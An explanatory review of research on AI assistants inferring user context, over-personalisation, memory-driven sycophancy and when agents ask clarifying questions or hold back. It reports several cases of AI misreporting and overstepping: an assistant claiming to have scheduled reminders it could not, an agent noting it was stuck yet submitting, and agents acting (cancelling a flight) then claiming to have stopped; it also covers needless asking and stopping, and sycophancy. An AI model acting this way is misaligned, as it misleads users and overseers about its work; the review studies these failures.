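The test of calibration, meaning the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, used the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its older claims. That's a big improvement, but 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 a program would have scored by stating 76% for every claim.

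In a second study, five people let the program record their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled claims as correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 the program would have scored if it had assigned 50% confidence to every claim. The paper describes the claims in both studies as calibrated, which seems generous for the second. But the errors came from underconfidence, which usually does less harm than overconfidence.

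It's also easy to make true claims about people if the claims are general. The program told one participant that they were aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most people. Another participant suggested using the claims in place of zodiac signs. To address this problem, Shaikh and colleagues also asked participants to compare the full program with two simpler versions. The full program won 62% of its comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the simpler versions, even though all three were about equally accurate.

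The five people in the second study also used an assistant, Gumbo, that offered help based on the claims. Gumbo used the expected-utility rule that Horvitz had applied in LookOut to decide when to interrupt, with a language model estimating the benefits and drawbacks. The rule alone let too many suggestions through because it evaluates each one separately, regardless of how many others the user has just seen. The researchers therefore added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

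Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant got a moving plan that accounted for her budget, her roommate and the move-in date, although half of her conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution. For instance, Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it couldn't do. All five participants were acquaintances of the authors, or acquaintances of acquaintances, so the study shows that this kind of inference can be very useful but not how often it would be.

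### What context adds to the finished task

A true claim helps only if it leads the assistant to act better. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated iPhone that holds 3,051 events from the history of a fictional user, Jordan Avery. All 130 tasks leave something out, and each missing detail is, by design, either recoverable from the history or known only to the user. For example, Jordan's past bookings show which restaurant "my usual restaurant" is, but not how many people are coming tomorrow.

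Without any history, the model Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the recoverable details right. Giving it the 50 most relevant events raised this to 63%, and the whole history brought no further gain. Accuracy barely improved on details known only to the user. With more history, the agent also asked less often, even about things it couldn't have known.

With the full history available, Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, correctly inferred 76% of the details that human reviewers had confirmed were recoverable. The researchers also examined failures by two of the other agents. In some cases the agent had not identified that there was a choice to make, and in others it had identified the choice but drawn the wrong conclusion.

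Other tests support the view that a modest amount of relevant context provides most of the benefit. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) tested voice assistants with and without digital context, and found them worse at inferring unstated intentions without it. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses real-world data, varied how much recent activity a model could see, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. Seeing more generally helped, but the gains were small beyond five minutes.

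Agents still do worse when they have to infer. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), six phone agents completed 59% of tasks with explicit instructions and 41% with implicit ones. When *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reworded website tasks as requests from particular people with their own concerns, nine models' average completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Part of that drop came from the scoring program, which counted runs as failures when the agent stopped at the user's request. Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile didn't close the gap. Its main difficulty was keeping to what the user had said through a long series of actions.

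Context can also mislead an agent. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes an agent that uses idle time to research what the user may need next. In a conversation about appealing an insurance denial, the agent covered everything the user needed and reduced the user's effort score from 10 to 7. In a conversation about which museum objects to conserve first, it covered only 7 of the user's 14 needs, while a version that just answered questions covered all 14. These conversations were selected to illustrate a success and a failure, so they don't show which is more common. Models also differ in how readily they act on context. In *PersonalAlign* (2026), Qwen models often acted on a user's history when they shouldn't have, while Gemini 3 Pro did fairly well with the same instructions.

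### Hundreds of photos of a golf course

In January 2026, Google released Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) recalls standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's tyre size. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres as one option because it found photos of family road trips to Oklahoma, and it read the licence plate number from another photo.

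Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, also gives an example of a wrong inference. Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that he loves golf, when he doesn't love golf but loves his son, who plays.

Alice's unbroken vase was good evidence that she cared about it, because it would probably have been broken otherwise. Hundreds of golf photos are poor evidence that their owner plays golf, because a golfer's devoted father would have them too. A program that counts every photo as a separate piece of evidence makes the mistake worse. If it treats each photo as 1.1 times as likely to come from a golfer as from a golfer's father, 100 photos multiply the odds in favour of golf by about 13,800. But the photos all have the same explanation, whichever it is, so the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first. A few photos showing who is holding the club would be better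 evidence than all the rest.

### Facts that are old, or about someone else

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of the same product, lists several ways the model uses outdated facts. It might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since divorced. It might also recommend the second book in a series because the user bought the first, missing the fact that the user returned it the next day. A receipt is strong evidence that the user bought something, but much weaker evidence that they still have it, let alone that they liked it.

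Letting claims expire at different speeds, as Shaikh and colleagues do, helps with facts that gradually stop being true, but not much with sudden changes such as a divorce. Marriages usually last for years, so a program should let the claim that someone is married expire slowly, but it will then keep using that claim after a divorce. To avoid this, it has to find evidence of the divorce and recognise that the person is no longer married.

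Ning and colleagues included ten tasks in which the fictional user's habits had changed. For example, he might have booked window seats for years but aisle seats in recent months. Agents were worse at choosing what the user wanted on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole. They were also worse on eleven tasks in which the request itself went against an old habit, such as asking for a premium ride when he normally takes the cheapest. Both samples are small, but the second result is more troubling because the user had said what he wanted.

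Other facts are current but describe someone other than the user. Venkatachary describes a user who buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for his brother and then gets suggestions for metal concerts. A shared household account causes the same confusion. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, the program inferred from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, that its contents reflected the recipient's own interests. The email misled the program by accident, but an attacker could deliberately plant false evidence of a user's interests.

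### When a group stands in for a person

An assistant that knows little about a user may fall back on what it has learned about people like them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked several chatbots popular at the time for recommendations. The user either stated which of four American racial groups they belonged to or revealed it through indirect cues. In both cases, the recommendations became racially stereotypical, and the chatbots' answers obscured the influence of the user's identity.

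Group averages can improve recommendations slightly. If people in some group really do prefer a certain kind of film, recommending it to a new user from that group will succeed slightly more often than a random choice. But this is weak evidence, and a few films the person has actually enjoyed would outweigh it. People who differ from the average also keep getting recommendations meant for somebody else. Because the chatbot conceals its reason, they can't correct the mistake, as they could if it said "because you love golf."

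Kantharuban and colleagues acknowledge that bias and personalisation are hard to tell apart, because people often want recommendations that reflect who they are. One workable distinction is whether the user supplied the relevant preference. A user supplies one when she asks for films from her parents' country, but not when her phrasing happens to suggest where they came from.

### True facts in the wrong answer

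Even a true, current fact about the user can spoil an answer. In Venkatachary's example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for help with a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. This is over-personalisation, the use of remembered facts where they are irrelevant, unwelcome or misleading.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about users, with 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 users. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, such as a keen cook's question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Others invited the assistant to agree with something false, or checked whether it kept giving nearly the same answer to different questions. The study combined six language models with four memory systems and compared each combination with the same model without memory. Memory lowered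 the scores by 26% to 61%.

Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up the user's hobbies in an answer about HTTPS and so scores almost 100% on those questions. But GPT-4o-mini also got worse at resisting false statements. Its score fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to 39 with the simplest memory system.

Hu and colleagues looked for the causes in both how the memory systems retrieved notes and how the language models read them. The memory systems returned notes even when none of their stored notes were relevant. After adjusting for length, the language models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention measures how much weight a model puts on each piece of its input. Retrieving only notes similar to the question wouldn't have solved the problem, because some questions resembled the user's interests without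 being about the user.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each consisting of a set of memories and a question. In 200 cases, the model could fail by using an irrelevant memory. In another 200, it could fail by deferring to the user's remembered beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The remaining 100 required the model to use a memory, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring all of them. The median failure rate was 53% in the first group and 97.8% in the second. The table shows the results for four of the models.

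| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a remembered belief | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

These figures don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that would make models fail. In the first two groups, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Newer models have since replaced all four in the table. Comparing the columns is more informative. GPT-4o used fairly few irrelevant memories but missed more than half of the helpful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never missed a helpful memory and still used far fewer irrelevant ones than Gemini 3 Pro. Using helpful memories and ignoring irrelevant ones therefore seem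 to be largely separate skills.

### Why knowing the user can make a model too agreeable

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real memories, unlike the invented ones in PersistBench. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot in place of their usual one. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full chat history or a short profile drawn from it, and had them respond to ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as too agreeable if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault.

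Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was too agreeable 30% of the time. Adding a profile of the user raised that rate by 45 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose by 33 points, from 36%. GPT 5.1's rate was 41% without context and did not change significantly with a profile, so a profile doesn't always make a model too agreeable more often.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information the model has about the user. The evidence doesn't really fit the idea that these models adjusted their answers because they inferred the user was sensitive or wanted support. The full chat history contained more information than the profile, but it raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. For the two models where the researchers could check, more accurate predictions of a student's personality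 didn't go with more agreement. Some models even became more agreeable when given unrelated conversations with no personal details.

The result was different for political explanations, where students rated how closely a model's account of a policy matched their own views. Having the chat history made no significant difference overall. But when the model could guess a student's politics very accurately, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Better inference would therefore make models mirror users' views more. Whether that is a problem depends on the request. Reflecting a user's preferences is useful when he asks for dinner ideas, but not when he asks whether he treated a friend badly, because that answer shouldn't depend on what he would like to hear.

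### Filtering memories and letting users correct them

One remedy is to retrieve fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only those sufficiently similar to the question. With a strict enough threshold, average failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, and failures from deferring to the user's remembered beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%, which is little better than having no memory. Having a second language model choose the memories had smaller effects. It reduced the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raised missed memories from 19% to 27%, but it hardly changed how often models deferred to the user's beliefs.

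Instructions to the model worked better than the strict threshold, though telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary made them miss useful ones. The instruction with the best balance had been refined automatically using past failures. It told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. Hu and colleagues tried five other methods of cleaning up memories after retrieval and found a similar trade-off. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20%, but often made the model worse, by as much as 8.5%, at recalling things it should have remembered.

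Only the user knows for certain whether a claim about him, such as that he loves golf, is true, so another approach is to show him the system's claims and let him correct them. Gumbo had a page where people could edit, delete or add claims. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), people asked for this kind of control, and one wanted to see how confident the system was in each inference. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should stop developers from hiding such controls deep in a settings menu.

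*What should AI forget?* (2026) reviews research that found people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see what it remembered. But a memory page that people like may contain just as many errors. The same paper points out that users have to notice what the system shouldn't have kept and then repair it one memory at a time. Some users would rather not look, such as one of Gumbo's users, who wanted to hide the claims about his abilities even if they were true.

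*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-term study of a companion agent, recommends two changes to make it easier for users to check the system's entries about them. The page should separate what users said from what the system inferred, so they know which entries to check first. Users should also be able to mark an event as finished, which would fix many outdated facts.

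Corrections don't always last, either. Woodward advises users to tell Gemini "I don't like golf" if it wrongly assumes they do. But Venkatachary admits that the model sometimes overlooks corrections, so a user who has said he doesn't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. He would be more likely to catch the mistake if Gemini gave its reason for the recommendation. Gemini tries to explain which information it used, and Jain and colleagues propose that chatbots show which memories went into each answer. A record of what the program retrieved is a safer basis for these explanations than the model's own account, since Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots obscured the influence of a user's identity.

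Gumbo assumed that one of its users wasn't familiar with PowerPoint. The advice that followed was useful, but he said he would have been happier if the program had asked him first.

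## Do current models ask when they should?

Gumbo would have needed three separate abilities to ask that user about PowerPoint: noticing that it didn't know how familiar he was with the program, choosing to ask instead of guessing, and asking before it wrote the advice. An assistant can have one of these abilities without the others. The studio's assistant might notice the two Sams and send the contract to Sam Lee anyway, or it might ask which one the owner meant after sending the email.

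### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered the questions, and another model sorted their responses into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions. In a separate setting, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

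Most of the models spotted 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but they almost never brought it up when told to answer. The Claude models asked most often, but included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of their answers to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

They also tried giving the models Wikipedia passages about each question. This raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less often. A passage about the 1982 film answers one reading of the Annie question, and the models seem to have assumed that reading was the intended one. Assistants that use ambient context could make the same mistake, because Tuesday's email from Sam Lee also supports only one reading. The agents on the simulated iPhone also asked less often when they had more of the user's history.

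The gap between noticing and asking is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Without the passages, several models also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions by chance. The instructions in the first setting also requested an answer, which does little to encourage questions. The models were already old when the paper came out in May 2026, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including versions of Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

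At least one newer model also rarely asks. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, when not instructed to ask, did so for only 1.6% and 2.0% of the queries in two deliberately vague sets. Two people judged 50 queries from each set and would have asked about at least 96% of one sample and all of the other. Unlike the model, though, they saw the complete version of each query beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing.

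Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports. They began with two weeks of real questions from three junior researchers. In 203 cases, a researcher had reworded a question after seeing the agent's answer, and in 176 of these the final version included something the original lacked. Of those 176 original questions, 45% left out a limit such as a time period or place, 37% left out the right technical term, and 33% left out a preference about the answer.

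Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents, one of which ran GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice the missing detail, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. Their reports met the user's needs less well, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before, so checking every citation would not have revealed the mistake.

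### Gaps that are hard to see

Ambiguity is the easier kind of gap to notice because the competing readings are present in the request, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains. "Sam" clearly fits two people, but nothing in the request hints at the studio's rule about its lawyer.

Some omissions are still easy to notice. An assistant told only "Send the contract" can't act without a recipient. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *LHAW* that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than leaving the detail out, because agents often guess its meaning with confidence. A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing recipient or a vague phrase, because the assistant can finish the job without it.

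In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder tasks are for models when the instructions are unclear. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it reads and runs its tools.

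When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. Some of those runs ended with the agent asking a sensible question, but the test had no user to answer it. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended rules fell by 73 points. One version of a scheduling task left out a ban on using certain protected information, so an agent could produce a good schedule and break the ban with no sign that anything was wrong.

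Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have let agents finish a good deal of the work they left undone but would have prevented few broken rules, presumably because agents that broke a rule had seldom asked anything. An owner who cares about such a rule should therefore state it in advance.

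### Gaps that appear during the work

Sometimes the assistant can't see a gap until it has started the task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks around such gaps for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Most contain three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't look up or guess. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a program that plays a knowledgeable colleague, but the program answers only questions about the blockers.

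On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start would miss most blockers like these.

The table shows how three models did when they had all the information and when they had to ask for it. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

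| Model and type of task | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions about a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
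| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent that finds three blockers out of four fails, although in an office that would often save some work. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, independently of the others. It then asks about all four in 14% of attempts and succeeds in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

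The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models seldom detected missing information and proceeded on false assumptions. Claude detected it more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

### Choosing which facts to ask about

An agent that notices several gaps still has to decide which ones matter. Tang and colleagues tested this with four recent models on their 43 planning tasks, where a simulated operator had the facts missing from the agent's records. The agent knew that its first plan would count, so it had good reason to ask before planning.

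When given all the facts, the four models produced an unworkable first plan on 5 to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the missing facts, that rose to 58 to 98%. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, and GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, did worst.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that made no difference. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, while vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change it. An agent that had worked out what its plan depended on would ask about vehicle 1's deadline but not vehicle 2's. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the ones that didn't.

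On 17 of the larger tasks, even that small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, which uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of their harmless counterparts. It asked often but didn't target the facts that mattered, so many of its questions had no value of information.

The test is stricter than most workplaces in that the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably reply that vehicle 1 has to be back early.

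### What people leave out of their replies

Most of these tests use a simulated user, usually a language model. Tang and colleagues checked how realistic simulated users are by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated user left out that fact in only 7% of its replies. People also wrote shorter messages.

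A simulated user that explains every mistake makes it easier for an agent to recover from a bad guess. The share of unworkable plans fell from 48.5% at the first attempt to 6.1% at the last with the simulated user, and from 32.9% to 7.6% with people. Because the final figures are so close, the difference in replies may not matter much when the agent gets a second and third try. It would matter more for an assistant that gets only one reply, because it can't work out from "No, that's wrong" which Sam the owner meant.

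The participants were not dispatchers or nurses' managers. The researchers showed them the hidden facts and a check of each plan, and told them to answer only specific questions. People doing their own jobs might explain more because they want the plan to work, or less because they are busy.

Tang and colleagues built a more realistic simulated operator from the human sessions and tested the four models with it. After up to two rejections, 42 to 58% of the plans were still unworkable. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, but its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58%. A rejection can thus partly replace a clarifying question, provided it comes before anyone carries out the plan.

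### How long an answer stays useful

Goal, input and constraint gaps also differ in how quickly an answer loses its value. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues gave an agent an incomplete request and turned off its ability to ask questions. They then supplied the missing detail in a user message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the agent would normally need.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. A case is one model working on one task. The first two columns come from short tasks that require several software tools, and the last from programming tasks.

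| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal, tool tasks | Missing input, tool tasks | Missing constraint, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% the agent did no better than if it had never learned it. Getting missing inputs helped less to begin with, and the benefit declined more slowly after the first drop.

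Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on the missing detail. Let C be the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. They reason that

value of the answer now ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C)

An answer that would have raised the success rate by 0.40 at the start can raise it by at most 0.10 once three quarters of the actions so far have depended on that answer. C rises faster for a missing goal than for a missing input because a mistaken goal misdirects every later action.

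The paper's abstract contains a stronger claim, that an answer of any kind leaves the agent worse off than no answer if it comes after the midpoint. The programming results contradict this. An agent that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for one that never learned of it. Late answers in programming also raised the success rate from 46% to 71% when they were about goals, and from 63% to 75% when they were about inputs.

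The claim fits only one part of the table, the missing inputs in tool tasks, where agents scored 0.25 with an answer at 90% and 0.33 with no answer. But there were only 28 cases, so the difference is about two successes. The results for missing background knowledge in programming show how unreliable such small samples are, since agents with the complete request scored 0.67 and agents that never got the missing detail scored 0.75.

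Late answers may help more in programming because an agent can rewrite its code, whereas the formula assumes that it can't undo what it has done. But the programming figures make late answers look better than they were, because some tasks normally took a single action, and in those all five messages arrived at the same moment. Overall, the experiment is good evidence for settling the goal early, but it isn't a good reason to withhold a late question if the agent can still change its work.

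### When models ask if left to themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on simulated office tasks in which the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked its first halfway through. The tool-task results suggest that this is too late for a question about the goal but may still be early enough for one about an input.

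GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, although the two models differ in many ways besides how they ask.

These ask rates reflect the models less than they seem to. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from the same office benchmark and found much higher rates. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference, but the instructions and the harness probably explain more. Huang and colleagues found that ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models. A developer whose assistant never asks might therefore check the harness before replacing the model.

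### Asking or stopping without need

In the study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was the most inclined to ask too much. Some of the study's 285 incomplete tasks had only benign gaps, so the agent didn't need to ask. On tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs, and having a user to ask raised its success rate by 32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much but asked in 73% of runs. A model that reviewed the conversations found needless questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked, and in 8 to 22% of the other models' runs.

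However, frequent questions helped in programming, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and didn't improve. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too much depends on how much a question burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues didn't quantify. They compared models by gain per question, which favours a model that asks rarely. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest gain per question, on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less overall than GPT-5.2 did.

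Models can adjust how often they ask when told how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to help, and in another that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its score for partly completed work by 26 points in the first condition and 17 in the second.

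Instructions don't reliably teach a model which questions to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In HiL-Bench, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on programming tasks were about a blocker. Some of the other questions may have been reasonable, since the simulated colleague dismissed every question that wasn't about a blocker as irrelevant.

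*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one of them, and should decline the other or ask a question. It gets credit for the pair only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. A test that only checked whether agents stop when they should would give full marks to an agent that always stops.

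The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at carrying out tasks (76.5%), and it got almost as many pairs right as Gemini. Some of its failures to act may reflect a lack of skill rather than excessive caution.

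The stakes seem to have made little difference to the models. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only involved reporting information. The studio's assistant should need more confidence to send the contract than to save a draft, but these models showed no sign of making that distinction.

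In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it acted first and then claimed to have stopped. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before telling the user that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late to save the reservation.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies. HiL-Bench is the best guide to how much has changed, because Scale Labs keeps testing new models on it. In the spring of 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 24% of the tasks when it had to ask. By early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 had passed 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, according to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

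Part of that rise probably comes from changes in the testing, since Claude Opus 4.6's score has changed to 38% even though the model is the same. Going from 38% to 80% would still be a large improvement, but progress hasn't been steady. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 32%.

A lack of programming skill doesn't explain the models' remaining failures. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a programming test without the deliberate gaps found in HiL-Bench. The same model passed 57% on HiL-Bench, which took its programming tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro.

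HiL-Bench also tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something themselves. An assistant without such instructions may ask much less. Since the pass rate counts finished tasks, a model can do well on it while asking many needless questions.

Results on how often particular models ask are the least likely to last. GPT-5.2 asked too much in tests by Pu and colleagues, while GPT-5.4, released a few months later, asked about only a quarter of the blockers in HiL-Bench. The timing results may last longer, because they seem to depend more on the task than on the model. On the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that an answer helped with largely the same tasks, and at largely the same times, for three models. But the results were less similar across all the paper's benchmarks, and a more capable agent might recover more easily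 from a late answer.

Some weaknesses persist in recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that broke unstated rules, and GPT-6.1 Sol still struggled to tell important facts from unimportant ones. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 62% of HiL-Bench, well above any model's score in the spring, yet 58% of its first plans in Tang and colleagues' study were unworkable. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent searching a HiL-Bench database will eventually find that "quick pit stop" is undefined, while nothing in the dispatcher's records in Tang and colleagues' study hints that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00.

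## How do people respond when an assistant asks?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated users, which read every question and usually answer it in full. Real people are less reliable. For "Sam Lee or Sam Novak?" to help, the studio owner has to notice the question, stop what she is doing, understand what it means, and answer correctly.

### What an interruption costs

The worked examples assigned each question a penalty of 1, or 5 if the owner is in a meeting. Researchers were measuring the effects of interruptions long before language models. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German students, play a personnel manager with a full inbox. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question roughly every two minutes.

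People finished the emails faster in the interrupted rounds, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, not counting the time they spent on the questions. They made no more errors, though their emails were slightly shorter. But they rated their stress at about 9.3 out of 20, compared with 6.9 in the quiet round, and they also reported more frustration and effort. A developer who measured only speed and errors would miss these effects.

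In one of the interrupted rounds, the supervisor asked about staffing, which was also the subject of the emails. In the other, the supervisor asked about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The staffing questions caused just as much stress as the unrelated ones. So a clarifying question can probably cause stress even when it concerns the task at hand. Unlike the supervisor's questions, though, it can help with the task.

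The timing of an interruption also matters. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students did similar tasks while a news quiz occasionally filled the screen, either between steps, such as just after a student had corrected a spelling mistake, or in the middle of one. Annoyance was 56% higher when the quiz appeared mid-step. (They also report this as a 56% reduction when it appeared between steps, which would be a larger difference.) Students interrupted between steps were not significantly more annoyed than students who weren't interrupted, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest effect.

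### Finding a good moment

An assistant has to infer when its user is free, since it can't ask 25 people to mark the steps in her work. Pu, Xia and colleagues (*Assistance or Disruption?*, 2025) tested this with 18 programmers and three versions of a programming assistant. One version mostly waited for requests, and the other two also offered help on their own. The programmers took about 19 seconds to take in a response from the versions that offered help, and 35 seconds from the one that waited. But they rated the versions that offered help 4.6 and 3.8 out of 7 for disruption, compared with 1.6 for the one that waited, and they finished their tasks no sooner.

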